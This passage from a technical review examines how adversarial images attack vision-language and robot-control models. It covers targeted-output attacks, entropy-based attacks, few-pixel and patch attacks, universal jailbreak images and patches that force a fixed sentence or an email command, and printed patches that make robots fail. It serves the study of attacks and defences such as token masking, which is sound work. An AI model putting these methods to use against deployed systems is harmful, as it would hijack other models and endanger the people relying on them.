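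The sparsity of L1 attacks depends just as much on the method. *Understanding Adversarial Training* (2015) points out that an L1 step changes only one entry or a few. Later versions let the researcher choose how many. *Multiple Perturbation Attack* (2022) includes a version that divides the budget equally among the k largest entries and skips those that would leave the valid color range. For attacks on models that match images with text, *A Unified Understanding of Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) uses a step that changes every entry above a chosen threshold. An attack on the same model and image can therefore alter ten values or ten thousand, depending on k or the threshold.

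None of this determines how many image tokens the attack depends on. To first order, summing |gᵢ| over the pixels of each square would show where in the picture an L∞ attack gains most. But self-attention in the encoder mixes information between squares, so the effect may reach the language model through the tokens of other squares.

### Raising the probability of a chosen output

The gradient g also depends on what the attacker asks for. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Attention! You Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, designed an attack called VMA that makes a model write a sentence of the attacker's choice. It looks for the image within the L∞ budget that maximizes the probability of the target words t₁ … tₗ. Taking logarithms turns this into a loss to minimize:

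loss = −∑ᵢ log p(tᵢ | attacked image, prompt, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁).

The attacker computes the term for the fifth word by feeding the model the first four target words, whether or not the model would have generated them.

Wang, Wang and colleagues first tried PGD on LLaVA and could not get it to produce the exact sentences. They blame the many-step structure of the loss, together with the abrupt effect of projection on the gradients. VMA avoids projection by writing each color value as

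a + σ(z) · (b − a),

where a and b are the lowest and highest values the budget allows and σ is the sigmoid function, which always lies between 0 and 1. The attacker can then change z freely. VMA updates z with Adam, an optimizer that divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. On the first step this ratio is simply the sign of the gradient, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Later, a color value with a small but steady gradient still takes nearly full steps. Adam therefore tends to produce dense perturbations too, for much the same reason as PGD.

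The attack succeeded in about 90% of attempts across four open models and 500 combinations of prompt, image and target sentence. Longer target sentences were harder to produce.

The loss depends only on the probability of the target sentence, so a perturbation that works through one image token has the same loss as one that works through all 576 if both make the target equally probable. The choice of target, or when the attack stops, could still indirectly concentrate the effect in a few tokens.

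A fixed target sentence makes some words more important than others during optimization. Suppose a target has ten words, of which nine already have a probability of 0.99 and one has 0.05. The nine contribute about 0.09 to the loss and the remaining word 3.0, or 97% of the total, so the next steps will mostly raise that word's probability. If that probability depends on a small part of the image, the attack may come to depend on that part too. A longer sentence could instead spread the attack's dependence more widely, since each new difficult word may depend on different image tokens. Keep-only tests on attacks with targets of one, ten and fifty words would show which effect is stronger. In the sliding-window experiment on Qwen2-VL, influence was uneven both for an image that forced one exact string and for a universal jailbreak image, so uneven influence probably doesn't require a fixed string.

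Stopping time matters mainly because an early stop can make an attack look more fragile. The even attack on 100 tokens described earlier fails after the loss of any four. If the optimizer had continued until each token added 0.02 instead of 0.01, the attack would survive the loss of any 51. Influence is spread evenly in both cases, but masking 5% of the tokens would stop only the first attack.

Stopping early could also change the real distribution of influence. Where the loss is linear, each token's share of the influence stays the same throughout the attack. If the strongest tokens reach a limit, later steps will increase the share of the others. If a token draws more attention as the attack strengthens it, later steps will concentrate influence further. VMA runs for a fixed number of iterations, and Shahgir and colleagues report that other attacks keep improving well beyond 300 steps,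 so stopping at the first success can't explain every case. Comparing the same attack after 50, 300 and 1,000 steps would separate these effects.

### Decisive output words and image tokens

A few words can decide the direction of a whole answer. He, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Few Tokens Matter*, identified such points by their entropy,

Hᵢ = −∑ p(w) log p(w),

where the sum runs over all words w that the model could write at position i. Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next word, and it is high when several continuations are about equally likely.

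Earlier entropy-based attacks altered the image to raise the entropy at every position in the answer. He et al. targeted only the roughly 20% of positions with the highest entropy and degraded the meaning of the answers about as much, so these positions account for a disproportionate share of the effect. Their full attack, which also uses a reusable bank of vulnerable words, succeeded in 93% to 95% of attempts.

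The estimate of how often such attacks produce harmful text is less stable across versions of the paper. In the first version, attacks on these positions turned 35% to 49% of harmless answers into harmful ones. The revised version, *High-Entropy Tokens as Multimodal Failure Points in Vision-Language Models* (2025), reports 20% to 31%. It also describes the saving over earlier attacks as "optimizing fewer decoding positions", whereas the first version described it as smaller budgets.

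The "tokens" in both titles are words of the answer, so this result is not evidence about image tokens. The difference can be shown in a table with a row for each word of the answer and a column for each of the 576 image tokens, where each cell records how much the word would change if a researcher restored that image token to its clean value. He et al. found that a few rows matter most, whereas influence sparsity means that a few columns do. Either can be true without the other, because one decisive word could depend equally on all 576 image tokens, and a single image token could affect every word.

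Evidence from ordinary images gives a further reason to distinguish the positions where a model is least certain from those most closely tied to the picture. *Rethinking Token-Level Policy Optimization for Multimodal Chain-of-Thought* (2026) measured how far the model's internal vectors shifted at each word of its reasoning when the image was removed. They shifted more at words for shapes and spatial relations than at high-entropy words, which often introduced a correction or a check. The two sets of positions are thus not generally the same, although an attack may change that.

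Decisive words could still lead to sparse influence by giving the attacker less to control. VMA's jailbreak controls only the beginning of the reply, because a model that has started to comply often continues. Changing one close decision may require fewer image tokens than dictating a full sentence. This is plausible, but testing it would require measuring both how decisive each output word is and how much influence each image token has, on the same attacks.

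### Objectives that select or spread tokens

Other attacks work on the image encoder's vectors and leave the final sentence out of the loss. Their objectives often specify which image tokens to change, in which case concentration can result directly from the design.

*PA-Attack* (2026) found that a vision-language model kept much of its ability with half of its image tokens masked, and that keeping the tokens with the most attention worked better than keeping random ones. The attack therefore weights each token in the loss by the attention it receives from the class token, an extra vector that summarizes the image. It recomputes the weights partway through because the perturbation has shifted the attention by then. If a removal test found that this attack depended on high-attention tokens, the result would partly reflect the weights built into the loss.

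Recent attacks on models whose parameters are secret tend to change much of the image representation. Shahgir and colleagues explain that these attacks alter an image so that several public encoders give it vectors similar to those of a chosen target image. One part of their loss, taken from an attack called PRAFAttack, averages the match over the 60% of patches that most closely resemble the target's patches. An attack that changed only ten patches would improve this average very little. The objective therefore no longer favors changing only a few patches, but the model under attack may still rely on only a few of the changed tokens when it answers. Such attacks would be a good test of whether influence stays sparse when the attacker has to change much of the representation.

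Even an attack without token weights can start from a concentrated gradient. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports that gradients through vision transformers are spiky and follow the patch grid. Two heavily overlapping crops of the same image gave nearly orthogonal gradients, so a step computed for one was almost useless for the other. The paper's attack averages gradients over several crops at each step and reuses gradients from earlier steps.

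Averaging gradients across crops can remove the concentration completely. If four crops give the gradients (4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), (0.5, 4, 0.5, 0.5) and so on, one entry dominates each gradient, but their average is 1.375 in every entry. The spikes may well come from the architecture, but the optimizer partly determines whether they survive in the finished attack.

### Comparing attack methods on the same images

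No study of vision-language models appears to have attacked the same images with different optimizers and checked whether the influence falls on the same tokens. Zhang and colleagues come close with two relatives of PGD, APGD, which adjusts its step size as it runs, and MI-FGSM, which adds momentum. At ε = 16, masking 5% of the image tokens cut the success rate of jailbreak images from 80% to 1% for APGD and from 96% to 4% for MI-FGSM. Both attacks are similarly vulnerable to masking, but the success rates do not show whether the masks covered the same places. Both optimizers also take sign steps, so they are not very diverse.

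*It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026) compares a modified *PA-Attack* with an attack called TokRA, which gives all tokens equal weight. The two also differ in optimizer and image resolution, and *PA-Attack* receives about 2.1 times as many image tokens, so even a measured difference in influence could have several causes. In *Break the Visual Perception*, Wang, Cao and colleagues plotted how far different attacks move the encoder's vectors, and their own attack moved them much farther than the others. Distance is a poor measure of influence, because a vector that has moved a long way may have little effect on the language model's output.

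In *Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021) directly compared L2 and L∞ attacks on image classifiers, using the same images and three convolutional networks. They divided each image into an 8 × 8 grid and ran the attacks many times, allowing changes in only some of the regions each time. A region scored highly if allowing changes there greatly reduced the size of the perturbation needed. They averaged this reduction over many combinations of regions, using a method from game theory known as the Shapley value.

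The L∞ perturbations covered the images evenly, but the importance scores varied by region. In a portrait, for example, the important regions were mostly on the face. The two attacks agreed on which regions were important, though far from completely. On an overlap measure from 0 to 1, their importance maps averaged between 0.68 and 0.76, while their maps of perturbation size averaged between 0.47 and 0.67. Two unrelated maps with values spread evenly from 0 to 1 would score about 0.5. Each average comes from only ten samples.

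The L2 and L∞ attacks differed in optimizer as well as norm, so their agreement more strongly suggests that the image and the network influence where a small perturbation is enough more than the attack method does. This supports the view that concentration comes from the model, but two maps can agree on the best regions without either being sparse. Convolutional classifiers also have no image tokens and no self-attention to move information between distant regions.

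The scores also measure something different from a removal test. A removal test damages a finished attack, whereas Wang, Lin and colleagues had the attacker start again without perturbing certain regions. When the important regions were excluded, attacks on these classifiers could still succeed, but the perturbation elsewhere had to be larger. The same experiment on a vision-language model would show how much larger ε must be when the attacker cannot use the preferred part of the image.

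## Attacks limited to a few pixels or one region

If an attack is allowed to change only sixteen pixels and succeeds, this proves that changing sixteen pixels can be enough. An attack allowed to change the whole image might not depend on so few.

One advantage of tightly limited attacks over tests on finished L∞ perturbations is that they leave the rest of the photograph unchanged. A successful patch attack therefore resembles a keep-only test on pixels instead of token vectors. However, the attacker optimizes a new perturbation for those pixels and can usually change each of them by much more than ε, so the same region of an L∞ perturbation might fail on its own.

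Researchers can also move the permitted region around the picture. If an attack works in only one place, something in the model or the picture makes that place vulnerable. If it works in nearly any region of the same size, the model doesn't limit attacks to particular tokens, even though each attack may still use only a few.

### Why a few input values can be enough

Few-pixel attacks began with image classifiers. In 2017, Su and colleagues introduced the one-pixel attack, which changed a network's prediction on most CIFAR-10 test images, as Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019) recount in *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*. CIFAR-10 photographs are 32 × 32 pixels, so one pixel is about 0.1% of the image, the same share as 49 pixels of a 224 × 224 image.

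Shamir and colleagues explain geometrically why such small sets can suffice. Suppose a classifier computes a score for each of m classes, and its only nonlinear component is the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The space of possible inputs then divides into regions, and within each region the scores are a linear function of the input. Choose any m input values and freeze the rest. Changing the chosen values by d changes the scores by Md, where M is an m × m matrix. If M has an inverse, the attacker can produce any small change Δ in the scores by setting

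d = M⁻¹Δ.

For example, with two classes and a matrix whose rows are (2, 1) and (1, 1), d = (−4, 7) lowers the first score by 1 and raises the second by 3.

To reach another class, the attacker takes any image of that class, draws a straight line to it from the original image and records the network's scores along the line. They then reproduce this path of scores by changing only the chosen values, recomputing M whenever the input enters a new region. Every step changes the same m values, so at most m values change in total, however far each one moves. Sometimes the new matrix at a ReLU boundary gives a step that leads straight back across the boundary, and changing one extra input value gives the attacker enough freedom to cross it. By this argument, about m + 1 values should be enough.

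An experiment on MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits, matched this prediction for ten classes. Shamir and colleagues made a classifier label an image of a 7 as each of the other nine digits by changing the same 11 of the image's 784 pixels in different ways. Their algorithm found no such attack with 10 pixels.

The theory allows input values of any size, but pixel values are bounded. If the rows of the matrix in the example were (1, 1) and (1, 1.01), the same change in the scores would require d = (−401, 400), and a pixel value on a scale from 0 to 255 can't change by that much. The count of m + 1 also doesn't apply to vision-language models, because self-attention isn't piecewise linear and a language model scores tens of thousands of possible text tokens at each step instead of ten digits.

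The argument still bears on inherent sparsity because the attacker may choose any m values. The theory therefore predicts sparse attacks almost anywhere in the input, and it gives no reason to expect a few special pixels that every attack must use.

### Scattered pixels compared with a compact block

In an early study, Botocan and colleagues compared attacks of different shapes on multimodal models. Their targets included CLIP, AltCLIP and ALIGN, which pick the caption that best matches an image, here from a list of 1,000 object names. The attacker saw only the probabilities that the model assigned to those names. The team attacked each model on 100 images that it had classified correctly.

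The attack searches for perturbations with differential evolution, starting from 300 random ones. In each round, it creates new perturbations by adding 0.55 times the difference between two randomly chosen perturbations to the best one so far, then mixing the result with older perturbations. It keeps the 300 best of the old and new perturbations for the next round. After 100 rounds, it has used 30,000 queries on one image.

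On CLIP ViT-B/32, 16 scattered pixels produced the attacker's chosen label for 68% of images, compared with 50% for a 4 × 4 block. With four pixels, the rates were 50% and 33%. This encoder divides a 224 × 224 image into 49 squares of 32 × 32 pixels, each of which becomes one image token. Sixteen scattered pixels can therefore fall in 16 different squares, about a third of the total, and would fall in about 14 on average if placed at random. A 4 × 4 block falls inside a single square in 84% of its possible positions.

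Botocan and colleagues suggest that slightly altering many tokens disrupts self-attention more than heavily altering one. If so, the scattered attack benefits from spreading its changes across tokens. But it also chooses each pixel's position separately, so it may succeed because it finds the most sensitive pixels. An attack that places 16 pixels freely inside a single square would help distinguish these explanations.

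Scattering the pixels helped less on AltCLIP, whose encoder uses 14 × 14 pixel squares and so has 256 image tokens. Scattered pixels did better with 4 or 9 pixels, but the block did slightly better with 16, at almost 50%. On ALIGN, which has a convolutional encoder, the 4 × 4 block produced the chosen label for 74% of images and some wrong label for 99%. Convolutional encoders apply small filters to neighboring pixels, and success on ALIGN rose most steeply when the block grew from 2 × 2 to 3 × 3, the size of such a filter. The paper offers this match as a possible explanation.

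The results on ALIGN and AltCLIP also show a limit of the search. Scattered pixels are allowed to be adjacent, so every block counts as a scattered attack, and the best scattered attack can't be weaker than the best block. When the block attack does better, the search has missed a scattered attack that is at least as good. The search had to set 80 numbers for 16 scattered pixels (two coordinates and three color values each) but only 50 for the block. On ALIGN, good blocks were also easy to find, since blocks with random positions and colors caused a wrong label for 85% of images. The 99% result is solid evidence that 16 adjacent pixels can be enough, but it doesn't establish that ALIGN is inherently more vulnerable to blocks than to scattered pixels.

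### A tenth of the image on a robot

The OpenVLA model turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. *ADVLA* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) attacks it by using PGD to push its projected image tokens away from their clean values. One version of the attack updates the whole image, and another updates only the 10% of encoder squares (about 26 of 256) that receive the most attention in the image encoder.

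The team ran 2,000 trials per setting in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of household tasks, and recorded how often the robot failed. The columns give ε on the scale from 0 to 255, with as many steps as the value of ε:

| Attack | Failures, ε = 2 | Failures, ε = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 23.50% | 23.50% |
| Random noise | 24.25% | 25.15% |
| Whole image | 39.15% | 90.70% |
| Top 10% of squares | 39.10% | 91.38% |

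With 2,000 trials, the sampling error is about one percentage point, so the two attacks are equally effective within the precision of this experiment. The ε = 2 column is more informative because a stronger attack could have caused many more failures than 39%, whereas failure rates near 100% can hide a large difference in strength.

If changing ten percent of the squares does as much damage as changing all of them, changes to the other ninety percent contributed almost nothing to the robot's failures. This is what we would expect if the model made attacks sparse even under an L∞ budget. But the paper's attention maps center on the robot's arm, and the arm must be visible for a controller to move it. The concentration may simply reflect which part of a clean image the task depends on.

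The experiment also lacks a control with randomly chosen squares, so the reported numbers don't show whether the high-attention squares matter more than others. If 26 random squares caused failures just as often, no particular part of the image would be critical, and a whole-image attack could work through many interchangeable parts of the image.

A small region is more likely to suffice in this setup because the attack succeeds if the robot fails in any way, and because the attacker perturbs every new camera frame, so small errors can accumulate over a long task. It is slightly unclear whether the perturbation is strictly limited to the chosen squares. The example images show changes only there, but the published algorithm adds random noise to the whole image before the restricted updates begin. Noise alone can't explain the failures, because it barely raised the failure rate.

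### How much the location matters

*Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (Kwak, Cao and colleagues, 2026) includes the missing kind of control, but for a different attack. This L∞ attack uses several public CLIP models to make an image resemble a target text, and the researchers then test the image on other models. The attack updates one region at a time, starting with those that receive the most attention. For the control, the researchers kept the same schedule but replaced these regions with random ones or with those that receive the least attention.

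On Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the attack succeeded on 49% of images when limited to high-attention regions, 47.2% with random regions and 46.2% with low-attention ones. On the open model Qwen3.8 27B, the rates were 47%, 45% and 43%. Choosing high-attention regions over low-attention ones raised the success rate by only 2.8 percentage points on Gemini and 4 on Qwen.

This makes it less likely that a few high-attention regions are indispensable. The evidence isn't conclusive for OpenVLA, because the attack moves through 30 regions and covers a growing part of the image, so the three versions may have changed much of the same area by the end. Kwak and colleagues also argue that if an attacker keeps updating one region, the rest of the image still supports the original meaning, so one region may not be enough to produce a targeted caption.

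*XSPA* (Hu, Han and colleagues, 2026) provides a stricter test by altering only the pixels on two diagonal lines that cross in the middle of the image, whatever the image shows. In the revised paper's default setup, the lines contain 1,532 pixels, or 1.04% of a 384 × 384 image. (The first version gave 1.76% for a 224 × 224 image.) Each color value may change by up to a quarter of its full range, much more than in a typical L∞ attack.

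The attack lowered the accuracy of OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 on 300 photographs from 97% to 30%. The accuracy of three other CLIP-style models dropped from 93–98% to 41–61%. Moving the center of the X or changing its angle made little difference to the attack, but making the lines wider or denser made it succeed much more often.

Hu and colleagues then compared attacking the X with attacking the 1,532 pixels where the attack's gradient was largest on the clean image, using the same ε, steps and loss. Averaged over three runs, changing the high-gradient pixels produced the attacker's chosen label for 94.4% of images, and changing the X did so for 83.4%. Position therefore matters, but a shape chosen without regard to the image still worked on most images.

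These two rates imply that at least 78% of the images could be attacked through either set of pixels. The sets may overlap, but they are unlikely to coincide because one follows the gradient and the other a fixed geometric shape. If an image can be attacked through two largely separate sets of pixels, there is no single small set that every attack must change. This comparison doesn't show whether one perturbation could use both sets at once, with each as a backup for the other.

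The X was much more effective at disrupting other models' outputs than at controlling them. GPT-4's rating of how well LLaVA-1.5's captions fit the pictures fell from 78.6% to 46.4%, although caption scores from a second judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed only moderately with GPT-4's. When the attack aimed for a specific output on 214 images, the perturbation produced the target label on the CLIP model it was built for in 177 cases. BLIP-2, a separate captioning model, named the target object in none of them, and LLaVA-1.6 gave the attacker's answer to at least one question in only nine.

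The high-gradient pixels did no better, succeeding on zero captions and eight answers, so the X shape does not explain the failures. They may have occurred because the attack had no access to the captioning models' gradients. The large drops in accuracy are evidence that changing about 1% of the pixels can disrupt an answer, but not that it can force a particular answer from an unfamiliar model.

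### Patches against models that write text

Ai, Chen and colleagues (2026) attack text-writing models directly in *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs*. Their method, HardPatch, uses only the text that the model returns, without gradients or probabilities. It divides the image into 7 × 7 cells, blanks out each in turn and measures how much the answer changes. It then fills the most sensitive cell with noise, tries random variations and adjusts the noise in the directions that bring the answer closer to the target text. If that isn't enough, it adds the next most sensitive cell, up to four in total.

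Ai and colleagues score an attack by the similarity between the model's answer and the target text, as measured by CLIP's text encoder. For questions about images from MS-COCO, a standard photograph collection, with LLaVA-1.5 as the model and "Unknown" as the target, the scores were:

| Image | Similarity to the target |
| --- | --- |
| Clean | 0.44 |
| 1 selected cell | 0.67 |
| 2 selected cells | 0.75 |
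| 3 selected cells | 0.84 |
| 4 selected cells | 0.88 |
| 4 random cells | 0.74 |

Random cells produced about two thirds of the increase from selected cells. As with the X, a good location makes the attack stronger, but no particular location is required. In a separate control, blanking out cells without adding an optimized pattern left the similarity at 0.46, so the effect came from the pattern rather than from the loss of part of the picture.

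The size of the cells hardly affected the similarity. Four cells gave a similarity of 0.87 both on a 5 × 5 grid, where they cover 16% of the image, and on a 9 × 9 grid, where they cover less than 5%. Area may still matter, because the attack stops adding cells once the similarity passes 0.8, and a larger area can't improve the score much after that.

A similarity of 0.88 is also weaker than an exact match. Unattacked answers already score 0.44, and "Unknown" is a vague target that many refusals or confused answers resemble. Scores were similar for the targets "I cannot answer" and "Bomb", which suggests that the method can do more than confuse the model, but we can't tell from the average similarity how often the exact text appeared.

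HardPatch did better than a whole-image attack that used the same kind of random search. With the same ε of 16, the whole-image attack took about twice as many queries and ended up further from the target text. It caught up only with ε = 64. As with the blocks on ALIGN, limiting the attack to four cells can help only because the search is imperfect, and the limit leaves it fewer directions to try.

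Attackers without gradients may thus produce sparse perturbations for reasons unrelated to how the model processes images. The exact reduction in queries is uncertain. Ai and colleagues report 100 to 300 queries per attack, but their stated settings of 200 random variations in each of up to 100 steps would allow 20,000 queries for a single cell.

### How small a patch can be

Researchers have measured the effect of patch size mainly on robot models, where a patch can be a physical object in front of the camera. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) tested patches on OpenVLA with full access to the model. The attack success rate was modest when the patch covered 1% of the image or less, but rose to 77% at 2%, 99% at 5%, and 100% for larger patches.

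OpenVLA's image tokens form a 16 × 16 grid. Depending on its position, a square patch touches 4 to 9 tokens if it covers 1% of the image, 9 to 16 at 2%, and 16 to 25 at 5%. The sharp rise therefore happens as the patch grows from touching a handful of tokens to about a dozen. Results varied most between runs at 2% to 3%, which suggests that patches of this size are close to the minimum for this attack and that small differences in optimization determine the outcome.

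Larger patches cause more failures across different models and attacks. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) increased its patches from 2% to 10% of the camera view, and all the robot models it tested failed more often as the patch grew. Patches also work when printed. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), an 18 × 18 cm printed patch in the workspace reduced a real robot's success rate from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another.

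A larger patch gives the attacker more pixels and reaches more tokens, so these curves don't show which of the two matters. An experiment could separate the two effects by altering a fixed number of pixels spread over 4, 16 or 64 tokens, much as Botocan and colleagues did with 16 pixels.

### From pixels to tokens to influence

All of these attacks are sparse in pixels, since their rules require it. The number of tokens they touch varies much more than the number of pixels suggests:

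| Attack and model | Pixels changed | Image tokens touched |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 × 4 block, CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.03% | 1, 2 or 4 of 49 |
| 16 scattered pixels, CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.03% | up to 16 of 49 (33%) |
| X-shaped lines, OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 1.04% | at least 28 of 196 (14%) |
| Patch on 2% of the image, OpenVLA | 2% | 9 to 16 of 256 (4% to 6%) |
| 4 cells of a 7 × 7 grid, LLaVA-1.5 | 8% | 49 to 100 of 576 (9% to 17%) |
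| Top 10% of squares, OpenVLA | 10% | about 26 of 256 (10%) |

The count for the X assumes that its lines run from corner to corner and that OpenCLIP shrinks the image to its usual 224 × 224 pixels. This gives a grid of 14 × 14 tokens, and each diagonal passes through 14 of them. The full 384 × 384 image would give a 24 × 24 grid, where the lines would cross 48 of 576 tokens, or 8%. The true numbers are somewhat higher because the lines also overlap the edges of some neighboring squares where they pass a corner.

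Either way, the X changes half as many pixels as a 2% patch but touches a larger share of the tokens. *Localize and Neutralize* stopped most L∞ attacks with 5% masks, and the X reaches more tokens than those masks could cover. So an attack that alters very few pixels can be less sparse in tokens than a much more visible one.

There is much less evidence on influence. None of these studies replaced image tokens inside the model to find out which ones the attack depended on. Hu and colleagues came closest with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to mark the parts of an image that support a model's prediction. On clean photographs, the marked area usually covered the main object. After the attack, it became more diffuse or moved away from the object.

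That pattern would appear if self-attention carried the effect of the lines to many other tokens, so that changing a few pixels had widespread influence. Another possible explanation is that the model no longer recognized the object, and the heatmap spread because nothing in the picture strongly supported the new label. By contrast, the sliding-window experiment on Qwen2-VL found narrow valleys for a 100-pixel patch, which suggests that the patch's influence stays in a few places. However, the two attacks had different shapes and targeted different models, and a thin line across the whole image has many more neighboring tokens to affect than a compact patch.

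A keep-only test on the tokens for patches with altered pixels would show whether changes to those tokens are enough for a given attack to work. If the attack failed, it would also need the changes that self-attention passed to patches with no altered pixels.

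## Perturbations that work on many images and prompts

An attack on a single photograph can exploit anything in that photograph, but a universal perturbation has to work on inputs the attacker has never seen, so it has to exploit something they have in common.

### Universality across images, prompts and models

The sum over prompts that defines a universal attack can also run over images and models. The attacker then looks for the perturbation δ that minimizes the total:

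total loss = ∑ₓ ∑_q ∑_M loss(M, x + δ, q).

Here x runs over images, q over prompts and M over models. Most attacks sum over only one or two of the three. A perturbation is universal across prompts if it works with new prompts, and universal across images if it works on new images. Success on models outside the sum is usually called transfer.

*Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) introduced single perturbations that fool an image classifier on many images. Each perturbation changed every color value by at most 10 out of 255, and it changed the predicted label of 78% to 94% of 50,000 new photographs, depending on the network.

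An adversarial image that works across many prompts but was made from one photograph can still depend on what that photograph shows. All three images in the sliding-window experiment on Qwen2-VL were of this kind. A single question that directs the model to one spot can't easily explain the narrow valleys in the experiment's curves, but the content of the three photographs might.

### What universality should do to sparsity

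Optimizing one perturbation for many cases favors effects that recur across them. The gradient of the total loss is the sum of the gradients from each case, so effects that agree add up and effects that disagree cancel. Suppose one color value has a gradient of 1 on every image, while another has a gradient of 4 or −4 with equal probability. On a single image, the second value matters four times as much. But over 10,000 images, the number Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used, the first value's gradients sum to 10,000, while the second's typically sum to about 4 × √10,000 = 400.

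These recurring effects could be sparse or spread out. A model might respond strongly to tokens at certain positions whatever the image shows, and a universal perturbation would then act through those positions. If the model instead responds weakly to the same texture in every square, the attack would repeat that texture across the whole image, and its influence would be spread widely. The model might also respond strongly to a compact pattern, such as a written word, wherever it appears. Influence would then be sparse, but which tokens are critical would depend on where the pattern is.

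A researcher could distinguish these cases by adding one perturbation to several photographs, finding the critical tokens in each, and then shifting the perturbation by a whole number of squares. If the attack depends on fixed positions, the critical tokens should be the same in every photograph and the shifted attack should fail. If it depends on a repeated texture, it should still work after the shift and after the loss of any small group of tokens. If it depends on a compact pattern, the critical tokens should move with the perturbation. No study of universal attacks on vision-language models appears to have made this comparison, so the evidence is indirect.

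In the original work on classifiers, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed five universal perturbations for one network, GoogLeNet, by processing the same images in different orders. The five looked alike, but the normalized inner product of any two was at most 0.1, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The perturbations had a similar texture in different arrangements, which fits an explanation based on a repeated pattern better than one based on fixed positions.

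However, this doesn't rule out a small shared set of positions. If two perturbations changed every color value by the same amount, agreed on 10% of the values and were unrelated elsewhere, their inner product would also be about 0.1. In LLaVA-1.5, 10% of the image is about 58 tokens, twice as many as a 5% mask removes.

### Fixed and moving patches

Bailey and colleagues trained the same attack under several constraints, so their experiment is the most direct evidence on position. They attacked a version of LLaVA built on the language model Llama 2, training on 52,000 instructions and testing on 1,000 others. They tried to make the model either reply to every instruction with a fixed sentence or output the email command. The table gives some of their results, including the smallest patches that worked.

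| Constraint | Share of image | Fixed sentence | Email command |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L∞, ε = 2 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| L∞, ε = 4 | 100% | 94% | 80% |
| Fixed patch, 40 pixels wide | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed patch, 60 pixels | 7% | 95% | 4% |
| Fixed patch, 80 pixels | 13% | 100% | 79% |
| Moving patch, 120 pixels | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| Moving patch, 160 pixels | 51% | 98% | 0% |
| Moving patch, 200 pixels | 80% | 99% | 36% |

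For the fixed sentence, the smallest patch that works is between 40 and 60 pixels wide if it stays in one place and between 120 and 160 if its position is random. The randomly placed patch therefore needs 4 to 16 times the area.

Even the successful moving patches had little room to move. The reported shares imply an image of 224 × 224 pixels. If a 160-pixel patch stays entirely within that image, it always covers the central 96 × 96 pixels, or 18% of the picture. The 200-pixel patch always covers 62%. The 120-pixel patch, which failed, always covers only the central 16 × 16 pixels. These results do not show that an attack can work from anywhere in the picture, and the larger patches may have succeeded partly because they always cover the middle.

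The patch may also need the extra area because of the encoder's grid. Moving a patch by one pixel changes the contents of every 14 × 14 pixel square it touches, so a patch that can land anywhere has to work under up to 196 alignments with the grid. If it moved only in steps of 14 pixels, the grid would always divide the pattern into the same pieces, and only their positions would change. Comparing the two kinds of movement would show whether the difficulty comes from the patch's position in the picture or its alignment with the grid.

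Bailey and colleagues noticed recognizable words and objects in the moving patches, which kept working after heavy noise or JPEG compression. Readable text plausibly solves the alignment problem, because a word remains legible however the grid cuts it. It also fits the idea of a compact pattern that keeps its influence when it moves. But Bailey and colleagues did not remove any image tokens, so it is unclear whether a patch depends on one word or on several that can substitute for each other.

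Zhang and colleagues repeated the attack on Qwen2-VL, where the difference between fixed and moving patches was even larger. Without a defense, the success rates were:

| Patch | Fixed sentence | Email command |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed, 80 pixels | 100% | 98% |
| Fixed, 100 pixels | 100% | 97% |
| Moving, 320 pixels | 48% | 0% |
| Moving, 400 pixels | 9% | 42% |

The drop from 48% to 9% looks more like a failure of the optimizer than a sign that this model depends heavily on where the patch is. A 400-pixel patch could contain the whole 320-pixel pattern inside a plain border, so it should be able to do about as well unless the border itself interferes. The larger patch did much better for the email command, which also suggests that chance affected the results.

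Weak optimization is plausible because each training step samples only some of the positions and the gradient is noisy. Training several patches of each size from different starting points would show how much the results vary. The results so far show that moving patches are harder to optimize, but not that Qwen2-VL gives special weight to certain positions.

Zhang and colleagues did not test a moving patch in their sliding-window experiments. Their masking defense stopped every fixed patch but not every moving one, which may mean that the influence of moving patches is more spread out.

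### Jailbreak images on several models

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested whether image jailbreaks work across prompts and across models, using more than 40 open models. For every model they attacked, they found a single image that jailbroke it, usually within 500 gradient steps, and that also worked with new harmful requests. These images had almost no effect on other models, even those with the same image encoder or language model. An image optimized against eight models at once jailbroke all eight in about as many steps as one model required, but it failed on every model outside the group.

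This is some evidence against the idea that attacks work by exciting a few positions that an encoder always makes prominent. If that were enough, models with the same encoder should be vulnerable to the same images. But two models could depend on the same thirty tokens while an attack has to produce different vectors there for each model, so it can fail to transfer even if the critical positions are identical.

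The exceptions support the same conclusion. Schaeffer and colleagues found partial transfer between models that started from identical weights and had overlapping training data. A rating of how harmful and useful the answers were rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the attacked model. The attack did not transfer to a model that started from the same weights but whose developers trained the projector alone first, then together with the language model. They conclude that how image vectors enter the language model is critical for transfer, but they did not measure which tokens mattered.

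They suggest that image attacks fail to transfer because the attacker has too much freedom. A 512 × 512 color image can take 256^(512 × 512 × 3) different values, a number with about 1.9 million digits, while a 20-token text attack with a vocabulary of 160,000 has only about 10¹⁰⁴ possibilities. Most images that work on one model may therefore depend on details that other models don't share. This freedom also makes an attack less likely to need particular tokens, and the eight-model result shows that an attacker can sometimes add requirements without making the attack much harder.

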